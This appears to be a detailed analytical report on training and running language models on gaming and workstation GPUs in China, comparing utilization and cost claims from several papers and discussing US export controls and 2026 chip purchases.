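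In the first phase, each card sustained a median of 238 TFLOP/s. This was 73 percent of the card's combined peak of 327 TFLOP/s, which the team calculated by weighting the 8-bit and 16-bit peaks by their shares of the work. With 96 cards, the speed fell to 192 TFLOP/s per card, or 59 percent of the same peak.

Speed per card fell 19 percent, mainly because the batch stayed at 1,536 sequences while the number of cards quadrupled. Each card did a quarter as much computing per step, but its gradient exchange shrank only by about half, since it held roughly a quarter of the model instead of half. The longer pipelines also added idle time. According to the formula for a simple pipeline, the idle share rose from 1.5 percent, with 64 micro-batches in two stages, to 8.6 percent, with 32 micro-batches in four. The added idle time accounts for about 7 points of the fall, and Luo and colleagues cite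 gradient exchange as a growing part of each step. Four times as many cards trained the model 3.2 times as fast.

This is still a good result for such a small model compared with a run on data-center chips. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes further training of Qwen3-1.7B on Turkish legal texts, on up to 400 H100s with a fast network. Median utilization was only about 20 percent of the H100's 16-bit peak, or 200 TFLOP/s per chip. This is hardly more than an RTX 5090 achieved in the second phase of Puro-2B, although the H100's 16-bit peak is almost five times as high. The two runs used different software and numbers of chips, and a better-tuned H100 run could be much faster. But fast chips and links do not guarantee high utilization, especially when a small model is spread over hundreds of chips.

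### What the $6,900 covers

Luo and colleagues calculated the cost by multiplying the GPU-hours of the final run by $0.31. They left out the network, CPUs, storage, data preparation, failed runs, preliminary experiments, evaluation and staff. The figure is what another lab would pay for GPU time to repeat that run, and developing the training recipe cost more. Leaving out the network would distort the total more for a larger cluster, because gaming cards need many servers and switches.

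In the team's price comparison, the RTX 5090 gaming card provides about 2.7 times as many operations per dollar as an H200. The H200 has a peak of 989.5 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and costs $4.00 an hour, which gives 0.89 × 10^18 operations per dollar. The RTX 5090 has a peak of 209.5 TFLOP/s and costs $0.31 an hour, which gives 2.43 × 10^18. The RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU that also lacks NVLink, costs $1.89 an hour and provides 0.96 × 10^18 operations per dollar, only slightly more than the H200. The saving therefore comes from the low price of gaming cards and does not extend to every GPU without NVLink.

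At these prices, an H200 could not have matched the cost of the actual run, because it would have had to sustain about 2,700 TFLOP/s and even its 8-bit peak is 1,979 TFLOP/s.

However, the $4.00 for the H200 is a rental price from a public platform, as are the prices for the other data-center and workstation chips, while the RTX 5090 figure is the team's own hardware and electricity costs spread over five years. The team used its own costs because Nvidia's license terms leave hardly any public rental market for the card. They come to 12,000 yuan (about $1,760) a month for an eight-card server in constant use, whereas a rental company has to cover idle time and make a profit. If the cards worked only half the time, the hourly cost would double and the advantage would shrink to a factor of about 1.4. Some private providers did confirm similar RTX 5090 prices to the team, which lends the estimate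 some support.

A fairer comparison would use the cost of ownership for both chips. An H200 would match the RTX 5090's cost per operation if it cost about $1.45 an hour to own and run, or $63,000 over five years of constant use. Schultheis and Alistarh put the price of an H100, which has the same peak speed, at $30,000. That leaves more than $30,000 for electricity and a share of the server. A company that could buy H200s at a similar price and keep them busy might pay no more per operation than the Tsinghua team did. Gaming cards are most attractive to buyers who can't do that. The Tsinghua team could not get Nvidia's newer data-center chips because of their price and government policy.

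The cards also explain only part of the cost difference between Puro-2B and older models. Luo and colleagues estimate that training Qwen2-1.5B would cost about $84,000 on rented H100s. A shorter version of their own run cost $4,400, about a nineteenth as much, and produced a model with a slightly higher average score. By the same formula, the shorter run needed about a sixth of the operations, and each operation cost less than a third as much. Better data and training methods account for much of the reduction in operations, and a developer with H100s could use them too.

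### Larger models on one to four cards

Each copy of Puro-2B needed at most four cards. Schultheis and Alistarh, at the research institute IST Austria, tested how large a model can be trained on only a few cards. Their software, LLMQ, runs on a single computer and uses the computer's ordinary memory to hold data that would otherwise take up GPU memory.

In the most extreme test, LLMQ trained a model with 7 billion parameters on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card with 16 gigabytes of memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, the model would need 112 gigabytes. LLMQ stores the optimizer's running averages at half the usual precision and keeps them in the computer's memory, along with the parameters and gradients. This takes about 54 gigabytes of the computer's memory, close to the limit of even a high-end gaming PC. The card holds only about two layers at a time, computing with one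 while it loads the next. It can keep working during the transfers because it processes many tokens with each layer before moving on. It also recomputes most activations during the backward pass instead of storing them.

The RTX 5060 Ti trained the 7-billion-parameter model at 1,400 tokens per second and 70 percent utilization. An RTX 4090 reached 4,300 tokens per second but only 61 percent utilization. The cheaper card has about a third of the RTX 4090's speed and the same PCIe bandwidth, so it spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data. High utilization can therefore mean that a chip is slow compared with its links.

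Four RTX 4090s trained the same model 3.8 times as fast as one. They also had enough memory to train a 32-billion-parameter model, which ran at 3,400 tokens per second and 51 percent utilization. Schultheis and Alistarh ran the same tests on four L40S cards, data-center GPUs with more than twice the 4090's peak speed. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the L40S cards were only about 1.2 times as fast as the 4090s, apparently because heat or power limits slowed them down.

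A model that fits on a few cards may still take too long to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model would need 640 billion tokens, which four RTX 4090s would take about six years to process. Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the RTX 5060 Ti would take more than three years. Schultheis and Alistarh intended the software for smaller, specialized models. In their tests, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on up to 30 billion tokens and fine-tuned two existing models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They estimate that four RTX 4090s could train the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens in about five weeks.

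Some useful models are small enough to train on a single card. *Asuka-FM* (2026) reports training a text-to-image model on one RTX 4090 in 149 hours, for about $49. The card reached 51 percent utilization and was almost twice as fast as an A40, an older data-center GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. The task needed only about 15 gigabytes, so the A40's larger memory did not help.

Schultheis and Alistarh also list the H100 as 6 times as fast as the RTX 4090 in 16-bit arithmetic, but it costs 15 times as much ($30,000 against $2,000). The RTX 4090 therefore offers 2.5 times the peak speed per dollar of purchase price, before the cost of servers and network. Matching the peak speed of one H100 takes six RTX 4090s, which draw up to 2,700 watts, compared with 700 for the H100.

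### Training one block at a time

Training only part of the model at a time also saves memory. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Train Models on Cheap Clusters with Low Economic Cost*, tested this method, called block coordinate descent, on servers with eight RTX 4090s. They divided each model into three blocks of layers and trained one block while freezing the other two, then moved to the next.

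A frozen parameter needs no gradient or optimizer data. In the 32-bit arithmetic that Liu and colleagues used, each parameter takes 4 bytes, its gradient 4, and the optimizer's two running averages 8. With a third of the model active, the average is 4 + 12/3 = 8 bytes per parameter instead of 16, so the model fits on half as many cards. Layers before the active block also need no stored activations, because the backward pass can stop at that block.

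According to the paper's abstract, block training lowers the cost of training a 7-billion-parameter model on RTX 4090s "to approximately 2.6%" of the usual amount. The paper's measurements contradict this. Ordinary training on eight cards took 1.45 hours and cost $3.37, while block training on four cards took 2.84 hours and cost $3.29, about 2.4 percent less. For a 2-billion-parameter model, block training raised the cost from $6.08 to $7.30.

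The abstract appears to present the reduction in cost as the remaining cost. It also lists the cost on A100s and A800s as falling to 33 percent, but in the five measured comparisons of 7-billion-parameter models on those chips, block training saved 33 percent on average, so two thirds of the cost remained. Those savings are substantial, but on RTX 4090s the method mainly allowed half as many cards to do the job in twice the time.

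Block training takes more steps than ordinary training to reach the same quality. Liu and colleagues estimate the savings for larger models by assuming that it takes 1.39 times as many steps on average. That average includes three small image-recognition networks that needed fewer steps with block training and two small language models that needed 2.1 and 2.8 times as many. In five of six further tests, on language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, block training took between 1.9 and 3.0 times as many steps. The projected savings for larger language models are therefore probably too high.

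The comparison between the gaming cards and the A100 also depends on a very inefficient baseline. Ordinary training of the 7-billion-parameter model cost 13 times as much on A100s ($43.74) as on RTX 4090s ($3.37). The RTX 4090 is more than four times as fast as the A100 in 32-bit arithmetic, at 82.6 against 19.5 TFLOP/s. But developers normally do most of the work in 16 or 8 bits, and the paper lists the two chips as about equally fast at 16 bits, so a normal training run would show a much smaller cost difference.

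### A test on 64 cards

*MEPipe* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied larger models on a cluster of 64 RTX 4090s. It aimed to reduce pipeline idle time without filling the cards' small memory with activations. Most of the team also worked at Tsinghua, and several later contributed to Puro-2B.

They solve this by cutting each training sequence into slices and sending them through the pipeline one after another. This works because a language model processes each token using only the tokens before it, so a later slice can follow as soon as the earlier ones have passed. A card can also begin the backward pass sooner and has to store only a few slices' activations until then. For a 13-billion-parameter model, eight slices per sequence reduced peak activation memory by more than 80 percent. Like zero-bubble schedules, the software also fills idle time with postponed gradient calculations. On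 average, training ran 1.35 times as fast as with existing methods.

The 13-billion-parameter model reached 116 TFLOP/s per card, which Sun and colleagues report as 35 percent utilization. This is lower than the 51 to 70 percent of the smaller tests because it assumes a higher peak of about 330 TFLOP/s, the RTX 4090's speed when it adds up the products of a matrix multiplication in 16 bits. Schultheis and Alistarh use 165 TFLOP/s, the card's peak with the more accurate 32-bit sums usual in training. Against that peak, 116 TFLOP/s would be 70 percent utilization.

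The 64 gaming cards took about as long per training step as 32 A100s. In October 2024, a server with eight A100s cost about five times as much as one with eight RTX 4090s. Four A100 servers therefore cost about as much as 20 gaming servers, but the test used only eight gaming servers, so the team claimed that the gaming cluster was 2.5 times as cost-effective. This figure covers only the purchase price of the servers. It leaves out electricity, and at full power the 64 gaming cards use more than twice as much as the 32 A100s.

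### How far the results reach

The table lists the main runs. A "speed test" measures how fast training proceeds without completing a model. The utilization figures are relative to the peak each team chose, except that the figure for the second phase of Puro-2B uses the peak from the first phase.

| Run | Cards | Model size | Training tokens | Utilization | Cost claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, first phase | 24 RTX 5090 | 2 billion | 439 billion | 73% (238 TFLOP/s) | $1,840 |
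| Luo and colleagues, second phase | 96 RTX 5090 | 2 billion | 960 billion | 59% (192 TFLOP/s) | $5,050 |
| Sun and colleagues | 64 RTX 4090 | 13 billion | Speed test | 35% (116 TFLOP/s) | 2.5 times as cost-effective as A100s |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 4 RTX 4090 | 32 billion | Speed test | 51% | None |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 4 RTX 4090 | 1.5 billion | 10 and 30 billion | 60% | None |
| Schultheis and Alistarh | 1 RTX 5060 Ti | 7 billion | Speed test | 70% | None |
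| Liu and colleagues | 8 RTX 4090, or 4 with block training | 7 billion | Small datasets | — | $3.37, or $3.29 with block training |
| *Asuka-FM* | 1 RTX 4090 | Text-to-image model | — | 51% (84 TFLOP/s) | $49 |

Gaming cards are clearly an economical way to train small models. Many university laboratories could afford the Puro-2B run even if the expenses missing from its cost figure tripled the bill. The size of the cards' cost advantage over data-center chips is less certain, because the estimates of 2.5 to 2.7 times the computing per dollar use different kinds of prices and omit different expenses.

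All of these runs were far below frontier scale. The 96 cards used for Puro-2B have about the same combined peak 16-bit speed as 20 H200s, which would fit in three servers. A training run of 10^25 operations would take about 600 times as much computing as Puro-2B. Splitting it among thousands of cards would require much larger batches or leave each card with little work per step. Puro-2B's second phase already lost speed on 96 cards because each had too little work per step.

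A larger model would also strain the cards' limited memory. Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B on about 700 tokens per parameter, 35 times the usual rule of thumb, partly because of the cards' limited memory and bandwidth. Adding parameters requires more memory and longer pipelines, whereas adding tokens only lengthens the run. They expect a larger model or cluster to need a new design for both communication and memory. The test by Sun and colleagues suggests that such designs can work at 13 billion parameters, but a frontier model may have a hundred times as many.

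The runs were also too small to show how reliable gaming cards are in a large cluster. If each card failed once in five years, as in the earlier illustration, the Puro-2B run would have had about a 60 percent chance of finishing without a failure. The reported cost counts only active training time, so it would not include time lost to restarts.

All the multi-card runs used RTX 4090s or RTX 5090s, which need a license or an exception for export to China. The RTX 4090 results should also apply to the permitted RTX 4090D, which is only slightly slower. Puro-2B would be harder to repeat on permitted cards, because the RTX 5090D V2 has only 24 gigabytes of memory and about 70 percent of the RTX 5090's TPP. Even with the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes, the team had to distribute the optimizer data carefully to fit the training in memory.

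## What developers report about large models trained on permitted data-center chips

Chinese companies have built models with hundreds of billions of parameters, far larger than any in the gaming-card experiments. Both critics and supporters of US export controls have linked some of these models to Nvidia's H20.

### What the H20 gives up and keeps

The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's peak speed, but its memory is larger and about 20 percent faster, and its links to the other chips in a server are just as fast.

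For training, the H20's lower speed matters most. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 5.9 × 10^23 operations to train. At 40 percent utilization, 1,000 H100s would finish in 17 days and 1,000 H20s in 115 days. By the earlier estimates, 1,000 RTX 5090s would need 41 to 47 days in the better arrangements.

The H20's memory and links make the work easier to divide. Two servers with eight H20s each can hold the example model with its gradients and optimizer data. If the eight chips in a server share every layer, they need about 1.5 seconds to compute one sequence, far longer than NVLink takes to carry the traffic between them. Eight H100s would compute the sequence in about 0.2 seconds, so the same traffic would take a much larger share of their time. An H20 cluster can therefore reach high utilization, but it needs 6.7 times as many chips as an H100 cluster to match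 its peak speed.

Running a finished model, called inference, puts different demands on a chip than training does. To generate one token, the chip has to read every parameter it uses from memory, but it performs only about two operations with each. The H20 can read a model with 35 billion parameters, which occupies 70 gigabytes, in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in 21, while the calculation takes either chip less than half a millisecond. The H20 is therefore about 20 percent faster for a single user, the same advantage that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, gives for inference in general.

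The H20's advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip reads the parameters once for all of them but calculates separately for each. In this example, the H20 falls behind at about 44 simultaneous requests, and at 300 the H100 is almost seven times as fast. Long conversations help the H20, because the chip must also store and read working data for each one. The H20 has 26 of its 96 gigabytes left for this data, while the H100 has 10 of its 80.

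A model can also need fewer chips if each one has more memory. vLLM is an open-source project that makes software for running models. Its guide *Hy3 preview* recommends running a 2026 Tencent model on eight chips with large memories, such as the H200 or the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes. Eight H100s have 80 gigabytes each, or 640 in total, which is too little for the 16-bit model and its working data. vLLM gives a minimum of 708 gigabytes for the related Hy3.

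Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers to a problem, and the developer uses the better ones to improve the model. Developers also have models write synthetic training data. IFP argues that these methods make the H20 important for developing advanced models, even though it is slow at conventional training. The H20's speed, 15 percent of the H100's, is therefore a good measure of its usefulness for pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, but understates its usefulness in later phases.

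### Hunyuan-Large and the H20 claim

Tencent, the Chinese internet and games company, released Hunyuan-Large in November 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model has 389 billion parameters but uses only 52 billion for any one token. At six operations per active parameter, training takes about 3.1 × 10^11 operations per token, less than a seventh of what a conventional model of the same size would need. The chips still have to store all 389 billion parameters, so this design suits the H20, which has a lot of memory relative to its computing speed.

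In Tencent's own tests, the pre-trained version of Hunyuan-Large scored 88.4 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 85.2 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model. If Tencent trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, it built a competitive large model on chips that were legal to export to China at the time.

Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) claim in *Whack-a-Chip* that Tencent trained the model on H20s. They say Tencent's README, the introductory document published with the code, explicitly names H20s as the training hardware. However, a copy of the README that the software index Ecosyste.ms last updated on November 13, 2024, about a week after the release, mentions H20s only for fine-tuning and running the model.

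Fine-tuning adapts a finished model with a relatively small amount of further training. Tencent tested this on H20s and found that adjusting all the parameters took at least 32 GPUs, while eight were enough for LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The README also recommends 16 H800s or H20s for running the model at 16-bit precision. These instructions don't cover pre-training, and Tencent's *Hunyuan Large*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, doesn't list any training hardware either.

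Gupta and colleagues also looked for clues in Tencent's training script. It uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, which rules out AMD, and a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, which rules out older chips. It also turns on direct memory transfers between servers, which Nvidia's software allows only on data-center GPUs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the code cannot narrow the choice further, so the script is equally compatible with A100s, H100s and H20s.

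The script is also weak evidence about pre-training, because Tencent published it to help others fine-tune the model. For example, the 32-GPU setup uses fewer chips by moving data into the servers' ordinary memory, since full training needs about 6.2 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, twice what 32 H20s hold. A company pre-training the model on thousands of chips would not need this slower setup.

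Tencent could still have used H20s. IFP estimates that a separate US limit on supercomputers allows a cluster of about 2,700 H20s, and it calculated that training Hunyuan-Large within that limit would have taken at least four months. At 50 percent utilization, such a cluster could process roughly 6.6 trillion tokens in four months, a plausible amount of training data for a model of this size.

IFP writes in its detailed argument that Tencent "may have used" H20s, but states as fact in its summary that Tencent installed them in a facility used to train a large model. Gupta and colleagues use the claim to argue that the controls are futile, while IFP uses it to argue that the government should tighten them. Neither cites a statement from Tencent that it pre-trained the model on H20s.

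### Ling and the cost of slower accelerators

Ant Group, the Chinese company behind the payment service Alipay, has been more open about using slower chips. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), by Ant's Ling Team, describes two mixture-of-experts models. The larger, Ling-Plus, has 290 billion parameters, of which 28.8 billion are active for each token. Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of accelerator. Training took about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, roughly 90 times as many as for Puro-2B.

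The paper labels the accelerators A to E and gives their specifications but not their names. It puts the cost of training on a trillion tokens at 6.35 million yuan (about $880,000) with the fast Device D and at 5.08 million yuan (about $700,000), or 20 percent less, with a "lower-specification hardware system". It does not specify which devices made up the cheaper system.

The table shows each device's peak operations per yuan and the utilization it would need to match the reported cost. That cost is 6.35 million yuan for Device D. For each of the others it is 5.08 million, assuming that device did all the work. The calculation counts six operations per active parameter per token.

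| Device | Peak speed | Memory | Cost per hour | Peak operations per yuan | Utilization needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 TFLOP/s | 64 GB | 7 yuan | 1.90 × 10^17 | 18% |
| B | 120 TFLOP/s | 96 GB | 4.5 yuan | 0.96 × 10^17 | 35% |
| C | 312 TFLOP/s | 80 GB | 10 yuan | 1.12 × 10^17 | 30% |
| D | 989 TFLOP/s | 80 GB | 27.5 yuan | 1.29 × 10^17 | 21% |
| E | 147 TFLOP/s | 96 GB | 5.64 yuan | 0.94 × 10^17 | 36% |

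Device D has the specifications of an H100 or H800, and Device E has those of an H20. Device E offers the fewest operations per yuan of the five devices, so it could only have produced the saving if it used a much larger share of its peak speed than Device D did. This is possible for a slow chip with fast links, and a utilization of 36 percent is not unusual.

Device A is the more likely source of the saving. It is the only one of the slower devices that offers more peak speed per yuan than Device D, and the paper compares versions of Ling-Plus labeled with these two devices. Device A may not be an American chip. Its memory size matches none of Nvidia's usual data-center chips, and the paper mentions that some of the hardware was not GPU-based. If the cheaper system consisted of Chinese accelerators, the 20 percent saving is weak evidence about chips below the US thresholds.

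The paper gives better evidence that slower hardware does not necessarily produce a worse model. The Device A and Device D versions of Ling-Plus scored 82.3 and 82.5 percent on MMLU, and 94.5 and 94.2 percent on a test of school mathematics. The base model did better than DeepSeek-V2 on most tests, but Ant acknowledges that it was inferior to the newer DeepSeek-V3, for which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s.

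The paper also supports the H20's reputation as a good chip for inference. Running the smaller model, Ling-Lite, with Ant's own software, one Device E generated 5,869 tokens per second, while one Device C generated 5,451. Device E was faster even though its peak speed is less than half that of Device C, which has the peak speed of an A100.

Training on several kinds of hardware took a lot of engineering. Some platforms lacked operations that mixture-of-experts models need, or performed them inconsistently. When Ant moved training between platforms, small differences in rounding could build up until the results diverged noticeably. The team also had to deal with sudden jumps in the loss and experts that received too many tokens.

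To reduce waiting, Ant used EDiT, a relative of DiLoCo that can synchronize after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps, so faster machines do more work between exchanges. According to the paper's introduction, EDiT cut training time by up to 66.1 percent. In the detailed section, the same figure is a gain in speed under ideal conditions, which would shorten training by only about 40 percent.

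### The argument that better software makes the controls futile

Gupta and colleagues dispute the assumption behind the export controls, which is that China cannot build the most advanced AI without the fastest chips. They argue that a chip's specifications do not determine what a developer can do with it. Engineers keep finding ways to train a given model with less computing or memory, and the export thresholds do not account for this.

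As evidence, they list methods that appear in Tencent's code or are common elsewhere, such as mixture-of-experts designs, sharding and 16-bit arithmetic. On an A100, 16-bit arithmetic can make training up to 2.5 times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. The American startup Tiny Corp. released modified drivers that restored direct transfers between RTX 4090 gaming GPUs.

A stricter threshold would start the same cycle again. Chinese customers are valuable, so Nvidia would design a chip just below the new limit, as it did with the RTX 4090D, and Chinese developers would adapt their software to it. Even if the limit covered every chip, Chinese developers would still have stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips, and later better Chinese ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that Washington should watch Chinese software as closely as hardware. They propose that the government identify harmful uses of AI,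 create tests for them and train models on limited hardware to estimate what China can achieve.

By peak 16-bit speed, it would take about 6,700 H20s to replace 1,000 H100s. Gupta and colleagues mistakenly say the H20 has three quarters of the H100's performance, so 1,333 would be enough. The H20 is therefore a much greater handicap for pre-training than they assume in this part of their argument.

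The main objection is that these software methods are available to everyone. Developers with H100s also use mixture-of-experts models, 16-bit arithmetic and sharding. If a new method halves the computing a model requires, a company with H20s can train a better model than before, but so can a competitor with the same number of H100s, and the competitor still has 6.7 times the peak speed. The controls can therefore slow China down relative to the United States even if they don't stop it from reaching a particular level of capability.

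Some software helps weak hardware more than strong hardware. Faster transfers over PCIe do not help a company with NVLink, and methods that save memory help most where memory is scarce. If Ant's lower cost came from the H20-like Device E, Device D sustained only about 3.9 times Device E's speed, although its peak is 6.7 times as high. These gains are limited because software cannot push a chip past its peak. Once a cluster of weak chips is well utilized, its owner can catch up further only by buying more chips or by finding training methods that competitors do not have.

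Chinese companies don't seem to regard software as a full substitute for chips. According to IFP, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion in early 2025, although roughly a million were already in China. IFP also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money was not the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." IFP argues that Chinese developers would probably have progressed much faster with full access to American chips.

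Ant's paper, which argues that slower hardware can be enough, also says many developers face "persistent shortages of high-performance AI accelerators" and presents its methods as a way to cope with them. It lists its five devices in order of availability, with the H100-like Device D fourth and the H20-like Device E last, so Ant apparently had trouble getting even the H20-like chip, which US rules allowed at the time.

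Chinese chips could eventually weaken this reply. Gupta and colleagues expected them to catch up over time and saw software as the main obstacle. IFP was more skeptical in early 2025. It reported that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, ran inference at about 60 percent of the H100's speed, and estimated that Huawei had components for only about a million 910Cs.

### Stockpiled, smuggled and rented chips

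A Chinese company may also have trained a model on chips that it does not mention. Tencent, for example, had chips other than H20s. The code for its image generator HunyuanDiT, released in May 2024, lists A100s as the hardware for its experiments. A November 2024 paper on a model that generates video games reports using eight H100s, and Gupta and colleagues connect it to an earlier Tencent project. Tencent could therefore have trained Hunyuan-Large partly or entirely on chips faster than the H20.

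Chinese companies could get such chips without smuggling them. They could buy A100s freely before the 2022 rule, and they stockpiled chips whenever they expected new restrictions. They could also rent chips. Gupta and colleagues cite a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime, both under US sanctions, used A100s through a cloud provider. But Gupta and colleagues found no H20s for rent from about ten large Chinese and foreign providers, so a developer that used H20s for training probably owned them.

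Developers also have reasons to be selective about what they report. They risk an investigation if they admit to using smuggled chips, and good results on slow chips make them look ingenious and advertise a low cost. Those that tried and failed have little reason to publish. Ant's paper omits the speed of the links between chips, the main difference between the H100 and the H800, so Device D could be an H800 that Ant bought lawfully in early 2023 or an H100 that needed a license.

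## How many gaming and workstation GPUs China has bought, and what they add up to

Developers disclose little about their hardware, but purchases also indicate how much Chinese companies rely on weaker chips. IAPS forecast these purchases before they became large, so its forecast can be compared with actual purchases in 2026.

### The IAPS forecast

IAPS simulated how many high-end gaming GPUs Chinese actors could collect for AI by 2035 if they tried to get as many as possible. The simulation treats them as a single buyer, "the stockpiler", in three scenarios:

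- In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports gaming GPUs legally but holds back enough to avoid provoking stricter controls. IAPS considers this likely if the separate controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on gaming GPUs does not change much.
- In the massive investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS considers this implausible, because imports on that scale would probably lead the Bureau of Industry and Security to step in. It serves as an upper bound.
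- In the improved enforcement scenario, the stockpiler has less access to the legal market and has to get some of its cards through illicit trade.

A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming GPUs over ten years. IAPS expected this to be enough to quickly replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Within five years it would be enough for a training run as large as the one IAPS anticipated for GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. The stockpile would still be too small for a developer to keep up with the most advanced models, and it would probably have at most a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips.

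The forecast depends on both price and speed. IAPS estimated that in 2025 a gaming GPU cost a tenth as much and was a third as fast, which gives it about 3.3 times the training speed per dollar. IAPS expected it to be only a fifth as fast by 2035, which would reduce the advantage to a factor of two if the price ratio stayed the same.

IAPS thought that Chinese companies would make a major effort to buy gaming GPUs only if they lacked domestic alternatives. It expected Chinese AI chips to be about as fast as high-end gaming GPUs, so a company with enough of them and good software would have little reason to import the cards. Smuggled data-center chips and foreign cloud services would also reduce demand for gaming cards.

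### What companies bought in 2026

In October 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese technology companies had bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs that year. The companies mostly bought the RTX 5090 and two workstation GPUs, the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX Pro 5000. *FT：陸企狂訂逾百萬顆NVIDIA遊戲與工作站晶片 補AI晶片缺口* (聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site) and *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs* (Tom's Hardware) summarize the report.

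Buyers turned to these cards because they could not get enough AI chips. Chinese companies such as Huawei, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon had more than doubled their output in a year, and the *Financial Times* expected the supply within China to reach 3.5 million chips in 2026. But it put demand far above 5 million, leaving a gap of at least 1.5 million. The summary in Tom's Hardware describes all 3.5 million chips as made in China, while the one in 聯合新聞網 says that factories abroad make about a million of them.

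IAPS was therefore right that demand for gaming cards would depend on a shortage of domestic chips. Domestic production rose sharply, but demand for gaming cards continued because the need for computing power grew even faster.

Software was another reason. Most Chinese technology companies had written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, before they had to consider Huawei's alternative, CANN. They can move those programs to an RTX card with little work, while CANN has a reputation for being harder to use. This advantage may shrink, since Huawei now uses AI tools to convert CUDA code and works with DeepSeek to improve its hardware and software.

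The one million figure comes from unnamed people in the industry, and neither summary independently confirms it. In the reply quoted by 聯合新聞網, Nvidia complains about US export controls and Chinese import limits but gives no sales figure. The report calls the cards compliant with US rules, although the RTX 5090 needs a license or an exception.

A few documents show plans to use gaming cards in specific facilities. According to a news report in LexisNexis, a June 6 tender by Urumqi Jiangsuan planned a computing center in Xinjiang with 12,000 RTX 4090s, more than 8,000 H200s, and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The RTX 4090s would have a quarter of the H200s' combined peak 16-bit speed, so they would have supplemented faster chips. The tender shows what the company wanted to buy, and the cards may never have arrived.

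### Why the cards suit prompt processing

The *Financial Times* reported that the cards perform worse than leading Chinese chips such as the Ascend 910C in most kinds of computing. Companies use the cards for simpler work, including prefilling, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's prompt before generating an answer.

Prefilling suits a card with a fast processor and comparatively slow memory. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and an RTX 5090 can read all of them from its memory in about 8 milliseconds. The card can process the tokens of a 2,000-token prompt together, so it reads the parameters only once. The calculation takes at least 130 milliseconds, so memory speed hardly matters.

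Writing the answer one token at a time depends mainly on memory speed, so the H20 does it well. A company can therefore use gaming cards to read the prompts, a step called prefilling, and pass the intermediate results to chips with faster memory, such as the H20, to write the answers. The gaming cards then need far less communication with each other than they would in training. A million cards bought for prefilling may never be connected into a training cluster.

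### Orders for the RTX Pro 5500

Nvidia unveiled another workstation GPU, the RTX Pro 5500, in September 2026. It has as many processing cores as the RTX 5090 and 84 gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia can ship it to China without restrictions, according to Stockton in *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*. If it relies on the data-center clause, its TPP must be below 4,800, so its peak speed is at most about 72 percent of the RTX 5090's.

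IAPS had observed that GPU makers usually have an incentive to make cheaper cards less useful for AI, so that companies buy the expensive ones. It warned that this could change if the cheaper cards became the only way to earn money from China's AI market. The RTX Pro 5500 fits that warning, with more than three times the memory of the 24-gigabyte RTX 5090D V2.

Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards at about $11,400 each, in an article The Indian Express carried as *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips* summarizes a November Bloomberg report on total orders and deliveries. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI firms build makeshift clusters from Nvidia desktop chips* gives figures from a December report by The Information.

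| Source | Chinese orders | Expected supply |
|---|---|---|
| 聯合新聞網, from the *Financial Times* (October) | More than 2 million | First shipments at the end of 2026 at the earliest |
| The Indian Express, from Reuters (October) | More than 6 million | 5 to 10 percent of the amounts requested; at most 3 million cards worldwide in 2027 |
| The Standard and Stockton, from Bloomberg (November) | About 6 million | About 1 percent within four months; 700,000 cards by the end of 2027 |
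| Korea JoongAng Daily, from The Information (December) | More than 10 million | 6 million cards over one to two years |

The orders probably exaggerate how many cards the companies need. A buyer who expects to receive a tenth of an order has good reason to order more than it needs, and canceling may cost little. The supply figures are a better guide to future clusters, though they differ widely too. If 700,000 cards arrive by the end of 2027, their combined peak speed will equal that of at most about 210,000 H100s.

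Deliveries depend mainly on Nvidia's production plans. Reuters' sources expect Nvidia to devote much of its manufacturing capacity from 2027 to Rubin, its next generation of data-center chips. Tansun Technology, a smaller Shenzhen-listed buyer that sells financial software and computing services, disclosed on October 13 that it had agreed to buy 20,000 cards. It warned that shortages or export controls could delay or reduce the delivery.

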